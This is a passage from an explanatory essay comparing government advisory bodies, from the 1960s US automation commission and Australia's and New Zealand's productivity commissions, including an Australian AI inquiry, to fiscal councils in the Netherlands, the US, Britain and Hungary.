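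Members recorded other disagreements in signed comments. Reuther and four colleagues thought the report lacked urgency. Reuther, other union leaders, Bell and Young also wanted national economic planning without compulsion and urged a study of the European systems. Philip Sporn, from the electricity industry, thought the report gave too little credit to technology. He called even a proposed standing body to discuss national goals a "denial of the essence of a free society".

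### What became of the proposals

Prout wrote in an article on the history site Bunk that the proposals were "ultimately shelved". That describes the late 1960s well, but several of the ideas returned in the 1970s.

| Proposal | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of 3.5% by early 1967 | The rate was 3.9% in January 1967 and reached 3.5% in 1968, with the help of war spending | Achieved late |
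| Public service jobs | Congress funded them from 1971 and expanded them to about 750,000 by 1978, then ended them in the early 1980s | Enacted, then dropped |
| Income floor for families | President Nixon's plan passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. Congress created a floor for elderly, blind and disabled people in 1972 and a tax credit for low-paid parents in 1975 | Attempted, enacted in part |
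| Free education for two years after high school | Congress created grants for poorer students in 1972, and some states later made community college free | Dropped nationally |
| Computerised job matching | Cities tested job banks in the late 1960s, and a national online service ran from 1995 to 2007 | Enacted late, then dropped |
| Federal control of the employment service | States still run it | Dropped |
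| Permanent help with moving for work | It continued mainly for workers who lost jobs to imports | Enacted in part |
| Insurance for private pensions | A 1974 law created a federal insurer | Enacted |
| Regional development led by the Federal Reserve, the central bank | Union and business members had both objected | Dropped |
| Standing body on national goals | Nixon had a small White House staff do similar work for about a year | Attempted, then dropped |

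The commission probably deserves little credit for the later laws. It took the negative income tax from economists such as Milton Friedman and James Tobin, and Reuther's union had campaigned for pension insurance since a car plant closed in 1963 and left workers without their full pensions. The report's contribution was to show that employers and unions could support such ideas together.

### Why the report had little immediate effect

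The report appeared when unemployment was 3.8%, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), and politicians were more worried about inflation. The commission had argued that higher demand would solve most of the problem, and demand was now high, so its remaining proposals looked less urgent. Federal money also went to the Vietnam War, which cost roughly $20 billion in fiscal 1967, ten times the proposed starting budget for public service jobs.

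After the commission ceased to exist, nobody had the task of pressing for its recommendations, and Congress gave no successor the job of updating its projections. A committee of the heads of ten departments and agencies had advised the commission, but the law did not require them to carry out its recommendations or explain why they would not. Holmes reports Prout's conclusion that the commission never achieved the reformers' old goal of a permanent mechanism for economic forecasting.

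### How the forecasts turned out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected the 1975 labour market for the commission. The outcomes below are the bureau's later figures, which use slightly different definitions.

| Measure for 1975 | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 88.7 million | about 86 million |
| White-collar share of jobs | 48% | 50% |
| Blue-collar share of jobs | 34% | 33% |
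| Farm share of jobs | 4% | 3.5% |
| Manufacturing jobs | 19.7 million | 18.3 million |
| Government jobs | 14.8 million | 14.7 million |
| Unemployment | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |

The projected structure of employment was very accurate. The unemployment rate was an assumption about policy, so its difference from the actual rate was not a forecasting error. But the commission had said that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, and it underestimated how hard it would be to get policy right. In 1975 unemployment and inflation were both high, so more spending risked making inflation worse. Wassily Leontief, who had developed the input-output tables that French planners used, had raised this problem in his December 1966 review for The New York Review of Books, asking how a government could keep higher wages and prices from absorbing the benefit of its deficits. The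 commission had warned about inflation but offered little beyond training and a call to find other remedies.

The members were right that productivity growth would not accelerate much, but they missed the slowdown that began around 1973. They also underestimated the growth of the labour force, which expanded by about 2.3% a year as more women took paid jobs. Bell, summarising the commission's evidence, predicted that no technology then unknown would matter much to the economy before 1985. The microprocessor, invented in 1971, was spreading quickly by 1985, but Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

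### Does the reasoning apply to AI?

People who doubt the current alarm often cite this record. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) recalled the 1964 warnings, and Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution* treats them as a cautionary tale. Frazier (2025), in *Lessons From 1955*, draws on an earlier congressional report on automation to argue for focusing on growth and adaptation. Recent American evidence does not contradict the commission. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young workers in exposed occupations but no widespread job loss, roughly as expected if technology affects which workers lose jobs and demand affects how many do.

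Bell also borrowed an argument from Herbert Simon, an early AI researcher who expected machines to think but not to cause mass unemployment. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will use computers for arithmetic and hire more stenographers. But this works only while computers are scarce enough to be worth saving for arithmetic. If an AI system can do either job for $5 an hour, a firm has no reason to pay a person much more than that. People may still find work, but the wage might be too low to live on.

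Leontief made the same point with horses. About twenty million horses worked on American farms and roads around 1910, after decades of growth. A commission on horses in 1907 would have projected more jobs for them and recommended raising demand for their labour. Tractors and trucks then did the extra work more cheaply, and by 1960 only three million horses were left, according to a passage by Brynjolfsson and McAfee in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Leontief concluded that the real issue was how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines, which the automation commission had avoided for the sake of agreement.

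The commission's reasoning therefore depends on people remaining better value than machines at enough kinds of work. Automation in the 1960s mostly handled routine tasks, so displaced workers could move to other jobs. AI that could do most cognitive tasks would remove many of those other jobs at once, although jobs that need physical skill or that customers want a person to do would remain. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) says that AI "is not mere automation", but people made similar statements about computers in 1964. A better test of the difference would be whether firms hire more people or mainly buy more computing when spending rises. The 1965 figures provided that evidence for automation, and an AI commission could track it by occupation.

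The income floor is less open to challenge than the diagnosis. Leontief thought that a serious minimum income could offset any loss in labour's share of national income, whatever the cause. Political support for it may be weaker now. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, rejected a universal basic income at the June 2026 launch of a private commission on AI and work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI* (2026).

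### The case for and against temporary commissions

A temporary commission costs little, and its members have no posts to protect, which may be why business leaders on the automation commission were willing to sign a proposal for an income floor. Such a commission can also succeed when its question is narrow and someone is waiting to use the answer. In 1974 Congress, which was already revising copyright law, set up a three-year commission on new technology. It recommended copyright protection for computer programs in 1978, and Congress largely adopted its advice in 1980.

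Critics see commissions as a substitute for action, a complaint that Time's *The Commission* traces to ancient Athens. Frazier (2026), in *We've Been 'Preparing' for the Future Since 1991*, recalls a Labor Department commission on skills whose advice never led to lasting school reform because it lacked sustained funding and political commitment. California has appointed a series of commissions on technology and jobs since 1963, and the California Future of Work Commission (2019) still quoted the 1966 report's demand that the burdens and benefits of change be shared fairly.

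A permanent body would have faced the same shortage of money in 1966, but it would still have existed in the 1970s, when unemployment rose and Congress created the public service jobs. The commission had said that such jobs should not replace existing ones, yet some local governments used the federal money to pay staff they would have employed anyway. By then the commission had disbanded and could not point this out. A bill introduced in 2026 to create an American AI commission raises the same question of who would follow up on its advice.

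## The productivity commissions of Australia and New Zealand

Unlike the American automation commission, Australia's Productivity Commission is permanent, and New Zealand copied it in 2010. New Zealand's government closed its commission in February 2024, while Australia's went on to advise on AI in 2025. The two had similar statutes and methods, so comparing them helps show what the law can protect and what depends on politics.

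### From the Tariff Board to the Productivity Commission

Australia's commission grew out of an argument about import duties. An Act of 1921 created the Tariff Board, which the government had to consult before it raised a tariff. The board held public hearings, but its terms of reference limited it to asking whether cheaper imports threatened an Australian product and whether a tariff would protect it. It usually answered yes to both. Holthouse (2014), in *Australia's Productivity Commission*, argues that compulsory consultation gave ministers a stronger reason to control the board. John McEwen, the trade minister, worded his requests so that the board could hardly refuse them. Australia's foreign affairs department published this admiring study after a visit by Indonesian planners.

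In 1963 McEwen made Alf Rattigan, a senior customs official, chairman of the board. According to Jones's much more critical history, *Australian Trade Liberalisation Policy* (2016), McEwen hoped for a compliant chairman. Rattigan instead found a clause in the 1921 Act that let the board open inquiries on its own initiative. The board's annual report for 1966–67 proposed ranking industries by how much protection they received and pressing those above 50% to manage with less.

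McEwen's government ignored the proposal, but Gough Whitlam, the Labor leader, took it up. Labor won office in December 1972 and cut every tariff by a quarter the following July. In December 1973 the *Industries Assistance Commission Act 1973* replaced the board with a commission that had to weigh how protection affected other industries, consumers and the whole economy.

Around 1990 this became the Industry Commission, with a wider brief that included railways, energy and recycling. Manufacturing accounted for only a tenth of its inquiries. The Productivity Commission's *A brief history* dates the present commission to a 1998 Act that merged the Industry Commission with two other advisory bodies. Labor, then in opposition, had promised to abolish the new body. The government needed votes in the Senate, the upper house, and Labor let the bill through after winning several amendments. Later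 Labor governments asked the commission to examine paid parental leave and disability insurance, and built two of their main social programmes on its designs. Both large parties had therefore helped to write the commission's rules and found it useful.

### How an inquiry works

An inquiry begins when the treasurer sends the commission terms of reference, which set the subject and the deadline. Cabinet normally discusses the terms first. The commission cannot start a full inquiry by itself, though unions, firms and state governments can lobby for a topic.

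The commission then advertises the inquiry in every state and territory, consults people with a stake in it, and usually publishes an issues paper that sets out the questions. Anyone may send a written submission, and many inquiries receive hundreds. At the hearings a witness usually gets about an hour. The commission publishes the submissions and the transcripts, so when a carmaker asks for a subsidy, its suppliers, customers and rivals can check its figures.

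The commission then publishes a draft report with provisional recommendations and holds a second round of submissions and hearings. Critics can correct mistakes at this stage, and ministers can identify objectors months before they have to decide anything. The commission signs the final report and sends it for printing before ministers read it, so they cannot ask for changes.

The treasurer must then table the report in parliament within 25 sitting days, which can take months when parliament is in recess. The government received a report on car manufacturing on 31 March 2014 and tabled it, with its response, on 26 August. No law obliges ministers to accept or respond to the advice, although the commission reprints their formal responses in its annual reports.

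Holthouse thinks governments are willing to ask the commission for advice because they are free to reject it. If they had to follow it, they would refer fewer questions or try harder to control the answers. Governments can also ask someone else. In 2008 Australia's Labor government wanted a plan for the car industry and chose Steve Bracks, a former Labor premier of Victoria, to lead the review. It then promised carmakers $6.2 billion, which the commission would probably not have recommended.

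### Who paid for protection

Rattigan's main tool was the "effective rate of protection", which Max Corden, an economist from Melbourne, had developed to measure what a tariff was worth to an industry. The rate compares the value a firm adds to its materials under the tariff with the value it would add at world prices.

Suppose a car sells for $100 on the world market and contains $60 of parts, which leaves the maker $40 to cover wages and profits. A 40% tariff on cars lets an Australian maker charge $140. If the parts still cost $60, the maker now has $80, twice as much as before, so the effective rate of protection is 100% even though the official tariff is 40%. Now suppose a farmer sells wheat abroad for $100 and spends $30 on machinery and supplies, which leaves $70. A 40% tariff on those supplies raises their cost to $42 and leaves the farmer $58. The farmer's effective rate is minus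 17%, because the farmer pays more for protected supplies but still sells wheat at the world price.

Before anyone published estimates of industry assistance, manufacturers and unions knew what they gained from tariffs, but customers and exporters could not easily tell what they lost. The Industries Assistance Commission included such estimates in its first annual report, and its successors have updated them every year since. In the Productivity Commission's *Opening Australia to the World* (2024), Michael Brennan, a former chair, recalled that the effective rate of protection for cars had come close to 100%. The Industries Assistance Commission also helped to build ORANI, a model of the whole economy, and let outside academics use it to calculate the cost of different combinations of assistance.

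The timing, however, does not suggest that publication alone was enough. Whitlam's 1973 tariff cut came before the first annual report and was officially meant to slow inflation by making imports cheaper. The conservative government of 1975 to 1983 received new figures every year but made no further general cuts. A 1982 report favouring general reductions had no effect until 1988, when Labor began the first of two rounds of cuts. The second followed in 1991, during a recession.

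Testimony from politicians is the better evidence of influence. For *Trade Liberalisation and the Australian Labor Party*, Leigh interviewed Whitlam, Bob Hawke, Paul Keating and other leaders, and concluded that the intellectual case for free trade had a powerful effect on them. Keating, who announced the 1988 cuts as treasurer, credited the commission with their intellectual foundations. People may prefer to remember being persuaded by an argument, but these leaders acted against the wishes of unions close to their party, so they had little to gain from inventing a reason. But Hawke had already supported the 1973 cuts while leading the union movement, and the estimates probably did more to give arguments to politicians who already leaned towards lower tariffs than to convert others.

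Jones thinks the commission won partly because manufacturers had no standard textbook theory to cite and most economic journalists sided with Rattigan. Academic critics doubted that the effective rate was a sound measure, and one of the commission's members dissented. The rate also leaves out things that defenders of manufacturing cared about, such as the engineering skills that a car industry keeps in a country. When one official body publishes the only regular figures, its choice of what to count can shape the debate.

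### Thirty years of advice on cars

Cars are a good test because the commission and its predecessors advised on them for decades. The tariff on imported cars was 57.5% in 1985. The government cut it to 45% in 1988 and then by 2.5 percentage points a year until it reached 35% in 1992.

| Year of advice | What the commission or its predecessor advised | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Keep cutting, to 15% by 2000 | Accepted |
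| 1997 | Keep cutting, to 5% by 2004 | Held the tariff at 15% until 2005, then cut it to 10% |
| 2002 | Cut to 5% in 2010 and end budget support that year | Accepted the tariff cut, but extended support to 2015 |
| 2008 | Go ahead with the 2010 cut and end support by 2015 | Made the cut, but promised support until 2020 |

Governments mostly accepted the advice on tariffs, sometimes late, and rejected the advice on subsidies. This may be because a tariff cut lowers prices for every buyer, while ending a subsidy in a marginal district mainly angers people at the factory that loses it.

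Imports rose from 20% of new car sales in 1985 to 46% in 1995. The remaining makers built fewer models in larger numbers, and their exports grew from about 24,000 cars in 1995 to almost 112,000 in 2001, nearly a third of what they made. But Ford announced in 2013 that it would stop production, and Holden and Toyota followed. Holthouse also blames the high Australian dollar and the small scale of production, so the commission's advice was at most one cause of the closures. The commission had long argued that buyers and other firms were paying too much to keep the car industry, but it had never tried to decide which industries should survive.

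The wider economic evidence is mixed. The Productivity Commission (2020) showed that productivity in farming and manufacturing grew while assistance fell, and that manufacturing shrank about as much in the United States and Germany as in Australia. Those countries did not go through the same reform, so the comparison is evidence against the claim that tariff cuts destroyed Australian industry. The evidence that the cuts raised productivity is weaker, because new technology was arriving at the same time.

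Quiggin (2023), in *The Productivity Commission Review*, makes a much less flattering comparison. Output per hour has grown by 1.6% a year since 1990, down from 2.4% in the 1960s and 1970s, when tariffs were high. Over thirty years, the faster rate doubles output per hour, while the slower one raises it by about 60%. In the 1990s the commission credited reform for a surge in productivity, which then faded. But Quiggin thinks growth slowed mainly because the economy moved from goods to services, where productivity is harder to raise. Neither comparison shows how fast Australia would have grown with its old tariffs. The reforms probably lowered prices and moved workers and capital to other industries, but the evidence does not show that they permanently raised growth.

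### The New Zealand copy

New Zealand founded its commission in 2010 under an agreement between the centre-right National Party and ACT, a smaller free-market party. Its design was close to Australia's.

| Question | Australia, since 1998 | New Zealand, 2010 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of a parliament with two chambers | Act of a parliament with one chamber |
| Appointment and dismissal | Governor-general appoints on the government's advice for up to five years, and can dismiss only for reasons such as misconduct | Ministers chose the members, and the governor-general could dismiss them only for just cause |
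| Funding | Government budget | Government budget, with no increase in the first decade |
| Choice of questions | Treasurer for inquiries, commission for smaller studies | Minister for inquiries, commission for its own research |
| Members | A chair and 4 to 11 others, chosen for relevant experience | Commissioners, whom successive governments replaced as their terms ended |
| Powers | None over policy | None over policy |
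| Duty to respond | None, though the treasurer must table inquiry reports | None |

The New Zealand commission drew criticism from both sides. Its first members included Graham Scott, a former Treasury secretary who had helped design the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s and had stood for ACT in the 2005 election. When Labour took office in 2017, some in the party wanted to close the commission. The finance minister, Grant Robertson, refused and appointed new commissioners as terms ended. The new board paid more attention to wellbeing and to how the gains from productivity are shared. Murray Sherwin, the first chair, complained that the commission had become politicised, while Labour and some Green politicians thought it had been political from the start.

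National and ACT returned to power in late 2023 and agreed to close the New Zealand Productivity Commission, partly to pay for a new Ministry for Regulation. The staff and commissioners learned of the closure from the published coalition agreement. Governments had accepted most of the commission's recommendations, and the Treasury supported it until the end. As Rosenberg points out, the new government could have had the commission review regulations. But a minister controls a ministry directly and could not have controlled the commission.

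Rosenberg served on the commission for its last four years, and before that was an economist for New Zealand's union federation, so this account comes from someone who lost a post in the closure. But the sequence of events is documented, and it supports the main point that the parties that created the commission closed it after the other side had changed its membership.

New Zealand had an earlier, similar experience with its Planning Council, which the government abolished in 1991 on the Treasury's advice. The council could choose its own subjects, and the responsible minister and the head of the Treasury sat on its board, which should have kept it close to decisions. Several of its papers had influenced the reformers who later had no use for it. But in the 1980s the Treasury gave up the goal of full employment, which was central to the council's work. The two also disagreed about the country's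 balance of payments, and some council members wanted to open up the economy more gradually. The Treasury's seat on the board did not prevent these disagreements, which were dangerous for the council because the Treasury controlled the money.

### Why some bodies last

Rosenberg lists five factors that help such bodies survive, roughly in order of importance, adapting a list by David Preston, a former Treasury and welfare official.

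| Factor | Planning Council | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the government of the day and stays independent | Resisted the government's new economic programme | Ministers set its inquiries, but both sides thought it partisan |
| Secure basic funding | Depended on the Treasury | Budget frozen for a decade, which cut back its own research |
| Acceptance by several parties | Weak | Weak |
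| A range of subjects it can handle | Very broad | Broad, with topics that changed with each minister |
| Independent of other agencies but on good terms with them | Treasury recommended its abolition | Mostly good |

The government closed New Zealand's commission even though it did well on the last factor. Its weak point was acceptance across parties. A statute cannot secure that in New Zealand, where a bare majority in parliament's single chamber can repeal any law. Australian governments often lack a Senate majority, so the treasurer there would usually need votes from other parties to abolish the commission. Rosenberg also notes that Australian governments merged and adapted their bodies, while New Zealand governments closed theirs and lost the staff's knowledge.

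Rosenberg counts thirteen independent bodies that have advised New Zealand governments on social and economic policy at some time since the 1980s. Five have closed, after three to fifteen years, and National-led governments began all five closures. The longer-lived commissions deal with human rights, children, retirement and law reform, and all except the Law Commission have a legal duty to monitor something or to rule on complaints. Rosenberg considers this a plausible reason for their survival. A government that closes a body with such a duty has to decide who will do the work the law still requires, a problem it does not face when the body only gives advice.

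Four commissions are too few to prove the point, and subjects such as children's rights may attract more public loyalty than productivity does. New Zealand's climate commission, which has similar duties, was only set up in 2019. Australia's commission partly fits the pattern because, as well as holding inquiries, it regularly reports on the performance of government services and on spending for Indigenous Australians.

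Rosenberg's proposals address these weaknesses. An endowment or five-year grants could fund an advisory body. An intermediary that answers to parliament could negotiate funding for several bodies at once and recommend their members. Ministers could be required to respond to the bodies' reports. Rosenberg also wants the bodies to review what happened to their recommendations after three to five years, which the automation commission could not do. Each measure would make closing a body harder or more embarrassing, but a government with a majority and a coalition agreement could still do it.

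### The Australian inquiry on AI

In December 2024 the Australian treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission for five inquiries into raising productivity, one of them on data and digital technology. The commission had already argued in *Making the most of the AI opportunity* that Australia should rely on existing law before writing new rules for AI. The technology inquiry therefore tested whether the commission would change its published view under public questioning.

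The Productivity Commission published an interim report in August 2025 and received more than 700 submissions on it. It delivered the final version, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), to the treasurer on 10 December, within the twelve months allowed. Published estimates of the likely gain from AI in multifactor productivity, the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, range from 0.5% to 13% over ten years. After examining the assumptions behind them, the commission judged a gain above 2.3% likely. By its "back of the envelope" estimate, this would raise output per hour by about 4.3% and add about $116 billion to national output.

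Output per hour rises by more than multifactor productivity because firms buy more equipment when each machine produces more. In the standard long-run formula, if workers receive 53% of national income, a 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity raises output per hour by 2.3 ÷ 0.53, or about 4.3%. The $116 billion is 4.3% of $2.7 trillion, roughly Australia's annual output, so it looks like the yearly gain at the end of the decade, not a ten-year total. At the bottom of the published range, the yearly gain would be only $26 billion.

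The commission said less about jobs. It reported that most forecasts showed AI creating more jobs than it destroyed, and that another government body had modelled early losses followed by gains. It wrote that the government might need to consider special help with retraining if many workers lost their jobs. Because the treasurer had asked about productivity, the inquiry gave little attention to incomes and the public finances.

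### Guardrails and the objection to them

The interim report's sharpest advice was to pause the government's proposed mandatory "guardrails", which were safety requirements for AI in high-risk settings, until government agencies had completed "gap analyses". In a gap analysis, an agency lists how people use AI in its field, works out what risk this adds compared with the present, and checks whether existing law covers it. If it doesn't, the agency should first adapt existing rules, then try rules that apply to any technology, and consider rules for AI alone only as a last resort. The medicines regulator had already reviewed its rules for medical devices that contain AI.

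The commission argued that AI mostly makes old harms, such as faked images, easier to cause and more common, and that heavy regulation could make Australia lose the gains from AI. It cited research on the European Union's privacy law, including one study that linked the law to a halving in the number of new apps. These studies measured costs to business, not the benefits of privacy, and the commission acknowledged that most covered only the short term. Several firms also said that uncertainty over the guardrails was making them wait. That is a reason to decide quickly, but either a clear law or a clear decision not to have one would end the uncertainty.

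The Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) is the most searching reply. The institute, an Australian non-profit research group, argued that the recommendations would make just as much sense if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport. The method therefore assumes a technology whose abilities stay fixed, whose risks depend on where people use it, and which experts understand. The institute argued that the most advanced general-purpose AI meets none of these conditions. Its abilities can change quickly and unpredictably, people put it to uses that nobody reviewed, and its developers understand little about how it works inside. Pausing the guardrails also assumes that waiting is safe.

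The institute wanted a national scientific body to measure what AI systems can do, so that regulators would know enough to act. It did not ask for broad regulation at once. Both sides wanted evidence before rules, but they differed on whether ordinary agencies could gather it in time. A gap analysis suits a medical device that does one job, but for a system that gains new abilities every few months, it may be out of date before anyone acts on it. The commission set no timetable for repeating the analysis, although on copyright it recommended three years of monitoring and then a possible review.

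The commission changed its position most on copyright. In August it asked for views on letting companies train AI on copyrighted work without permission. The Australian Computer Society reported that musicians' organisations objected strongly and that the industry minister said the government had no plans to change the law. In its final report, the commission called any change premature. The draft stage lets the commission both learn from submissions and find out what ministers would refuse, and either may explain the change in position.

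### What the government did with the advice

In August 2025 ACS described the government as preparing to regulate AI, possibly with a dedicated law, while unions were demanding one. Chalmers promised a "middle course". By the time the commission published its final report, the government had released a National AI Plan that relied on existing law. The report welcomed the plan and dropped the separate recommendation to pause the guardrails because it was out of date.

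In this case ministers proposed guardrails, received contrary advice from the commission and changed course. This suggests that the commission influenced them, but does not prove it. Technology firms had also lobbied against the guardrails, and the commission had argued for relying on existing law before this inquiry began. At the least, its report gave ministers a respectable reason to do what much of industry wanted.

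The government released the five final reports on 19 December. They contained 47 recommendations, according to the Productivity Commission's *Five pillars of productivity inquiries* (2025). In the May 2026 Budget's *Productivity Package*, the Australian Government claimed progress on 13 of the 17 reform areas that the commission had identified. This was the government's assessment of its own work, and "progress" can mean anything from holding a meeting to passing a law. The government also repeated the estimate for AI as "at least" 4.3%, but left out the warning about uncertainty and the much lower figure at the bottom of the range.

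On safety, the government pointed to existing law, a new AI Safety Institute and an elevated forum on AI and employment. The safety institute comes closer to what Gradient wanted than the commission's draft did. Its ability to keep up with the technology will depend on its staff and powers, and a budget factsheet is not enough to judge those.

### A proposal to replace the commission

The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare organisations, wants to replace the Productivity Commission with a council and a set of expert commissions. Its *Whole of government advisory structures* proposes a National Reform Council, established by law, with members from government, business, unions, and community and environmental groups, as well as independent experts. A fixed number of expert commissions would work under the council on subjects such as full employment, poverty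 and digital transformation.

The proposed council would address a weakness of the AI inquiry, because its brief for full employment and public revenue would mean it could study job losses, incomes and taxes alongside productivity. It would also include people outside firms and unions, whom the Dutch council serves less well. But its members would have their own interests to defend. Australian manufacturers and unions agreed for decades that tariff protection should stay, and a council of both would probably have recommended keeping it. Quiggin considers it an open question whether a body so closely tied to the market reforms of the last century deserves to continue. A reformed commission with a wider brief would keep the public inquiries and published estimates, though the treasurer would still choose the questions.

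## Fiscal councils in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Hungary

Australia's Productivity Commission gained part of its influence by publishing the effective rate of protection every year. Fiscal councils depend even more on published figures, because most cannot block a budget or order a minister to change one.

Fiscal councils have influence because every budget depends on a forecast. Suppose a country has a national income of £3,000 billion and the state collects 40% of it. If the finance minister assumes growth of 2% a year instead of 1.5%, projected national income after five years is about £80 billion higher and projected revenue about £32 billion higher, with no tax rise. The minister can then promise to spend money that may never arrive. If an independent body has already published a forecast of 1.5%, and parliament, journalists and the investors who lend to the government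 pay attention to it, the minister has to defend the difference to them.

### The Dutch planning bureau and party manifestos

The Dutch government set up the Central Planning Bureau (CPB) in 1945 under the economist Jan Tinbergen, and a 1947 Act gave it a legal basis. Despite its name, it forecasts and analyses but does not plan. It belongs to the economics ministry, whose minister appoints its director, so it has little formal protection from political interference. Cabinets still build their budgets on its forecasts, and its director has often sat on the Social and Economic Council. Coalition government probably explains much of the CPB's influence, because each party wants figures that its partners could not have adjusted.

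Since 1986 the bureau has also costed election manifestos for parties that ask. Its economists ask each party for missing details, such as which tax would rise, by how much and when, and then estimate the effects of the proposals on the budget, jobs and the incomes of different households. The party sees provisional results and can revise its plans before the bureau publishes the figures for all the parties together. Three parties took part in 1986 and eleven in 2017.

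A party that promises tax cuts, more spending and a smaller deficit has to make its figures add up before the campaign ends. The bureau's results also give the parties a common set of figures for coalition talks. But parties learn which measures do well in the bureau's models and write their manifestos accordingly. Better teaching, for example, costs money immediately, but most of its economic benefit comes decades later and is hard to estimate. Taking part is voluntary, and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom won the most seats in 2023 without submitting its manifesto.

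### Pricing bills for the US Congress

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, during a dispute with President Richard Nixon, who had refused to spend money that Congress had approved. Until then, legislators had relied largely on the president's budget office for figures. The presiding officers of the two chambers appoint the CBO's director for four years, and either chamber can vote to dismiss the director. The office makes no policy recommendations.

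When a committee approves a bill, the CBO estimates how it would change spending, revenue and the deficit, usually over ten years, compared with a baseline in which existing laws stay the same. The estimates shape bills before a vote. The drafters of the 2010 health insurance law adjusted it repeatedly to keep its estimated cost under $1 trillion and lower the estimated deficit. In 2017 the CBO estimated that a Republican bill to replace that law would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Opponents often quoted the figure, and the repeal effort failed in the Senate, though several Republican senators also had other objections.

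Legislators can get around the estimates. The House passed a revised version of the 2017 bill before the CBO had estimated its effects. In 2025 Senate Republicans measured a large tax and spending law against a baseline that already assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, so most of the cost of extending them was not counted. The CBO kept to its usual method, but Congress still passed the law. CBO (2026) reported that the law had added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits from 2026 to 2035.

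The CBO can also be influential and wrong. In 2010 it expected about twice as many people to buy health insurance on the new public marketplaces in 2016 as did. But it has kept the attention of both parties. Its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) answers written questions from Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, after the CBO's director testified on the 2026 outlook. New Zealand's Productivity Commission lacked such support from both parties.

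### Britain's official forecaster

The British government created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, and an Act of 2011 gave it a statutory basis. A committee of three experts at the office now writes the forecasts that the Chancellor's plans depend on, which the Chancellor's own department used to produce. The Chancellor chooses the members, but a parliamentary committee must consent to their appointment or dismissal. The government has promised to explain to parliament any disagreement with a forecast, a form of "comply or explain". The law also requires the office to assess its own accuracy every year, as in OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026).

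The OBR works closely with the departments it checks. According to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), it gave the Chancellor a forecast on 18 September that excluded any new policies. The Treasury sent back a package of measures a week later, and the two sides exchanged further versions until 22 October. Tax and welfare officials estimated what each measure would cost, and the OBR questioned their methods. Its staff declined to certify one costing because ministers had changed the details after the deadline. The OBR's members wrote that nobody had pressed them to change a conclusion. The OBR also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers.

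The OBR checks the cost of the government's policies but, unlike the Dutch bureau, cannot cost the opposition's. Labour asked for the OBR to be allowed to do so in 2013, and the government refused.

The OBR's figures can influence policy too much. Its October 2026 forecast shows the government meeting its main target, a surplus on day-to-day spending in 2029–30, by £15 billion. Since 2010, its three-year-ahead borrowing forecasts have missed the outcome by a median of £34 billion, and it puts the chance of meeting the target at 56%. Yet in March 2025, when the OBR judged that disability benefit cuts would save less than ministers had expected, the Treasury added further welfare cuts late in the process. The final margin was £9.9 billion, exactly what it had been the previous autumn. Parliament has since changed the law so that the OBR judges the targets once a year, according to the OBR's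 *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). This gives ministers fewer reasons to rewrite policy over small revisions, but it also reduces the formal checks on them.

### Hungary's council and its replacement

Hungary's parliament created a fiscal council in 2008, after years of large deficits and optimistic budgets. The president, the central bank governor and the head of the state audit office each nominated a member, and parliament elected all three to nine-year terms. The chair, György Kopits, had worked at the International Monetary Fund. The council's professional staff built their own forecasting models.

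In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. The fiscal council criticised the new government's budget for 2011, and parliament responded by cutting almost all the council's funding and closing its office at the end of 2010. The members could do little without staff, so the government did not need to dismiss anyone for a critical finding.

Parliament then created a new council, made up of the central bank governor, the head of the audit office and a chair appointed by the president. The constitution that took effect in 2012 lets this council refuse consent to a budget, a power the Dutch, American and British bodies do not have. But the council had almost no analysts of its own at first and did not block a budget in its first decade. A veto does little to restrain a government when its holders owe their posts to the governing majority and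 lack the staff to test the government's figures.

| Question | Dutch bureau | CBO | OBR | Hungary's first council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of 1947 | Act of 1974 | Act of 2011 | Act of 2008 |
| Appointment and dismissal | Economics minister appoints the director | Congress's presiding officers appoint, and either chamber can dismiss | Chancellor, with a parliamentary committee's consent | Parliament, for nine years |
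| Funding | Ministry budget | Congress | Treasury | State budget, cut for 2011 |
| Choice of questions | Forecasts, requests and its own studies | Congress | Set by law, without opposition policies | Budget and bills, by law |
| Members | Economists in the civil service | Non-partisan staff | Three experts and civil servants | Three experts and staff |
| Powers | None | A right to information from federal agencies | A right to information | None over the budget |
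| Duty to respond | None | None | Government explains if it disagrees | None |

The Dutch bureau has less legal protection than Hungary's first council had, but it has lasted about eighty years, while the Hungarian council worked for less than two. Habit and coalition politics protect the Dutch bureau better than nine-year terms protected the Hungarian council. This makes the Dutch bureau's protection hard to reproduce in a new body, because its designers can write long terms into a statute but can't legislate a tradition.

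### The mini-budget of September 2022

Kwasi Kwarteng became Britain's Chancellor on 6 September 2022 in Liz Truss's new government. The Office for Budget Responsibility sent him a draft forecast that day and offered to update it for his first big announcement, but he did not take up the offer. On 23 September he announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026–27, on top of expensive help with energy bills, and published no forecast of what they would do to borrowing.

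The pound fell from about $1.13 before the announcement to a record low of about $1.03 the following Monday. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from 3.8% to about 5% in less than a week. A bond that pays £3.80 a year and returns £100 after 30 years is worth £100 when the market rate is 3.8%, but about £82 when it is 5%. Many pension funds had invested borrowed money in such bonds. A fund that had put £100 of its own money and £200 of borrowed money into them would have lost about £55, and its lenders would have demanded more security. Funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led lenders to demand still more security.

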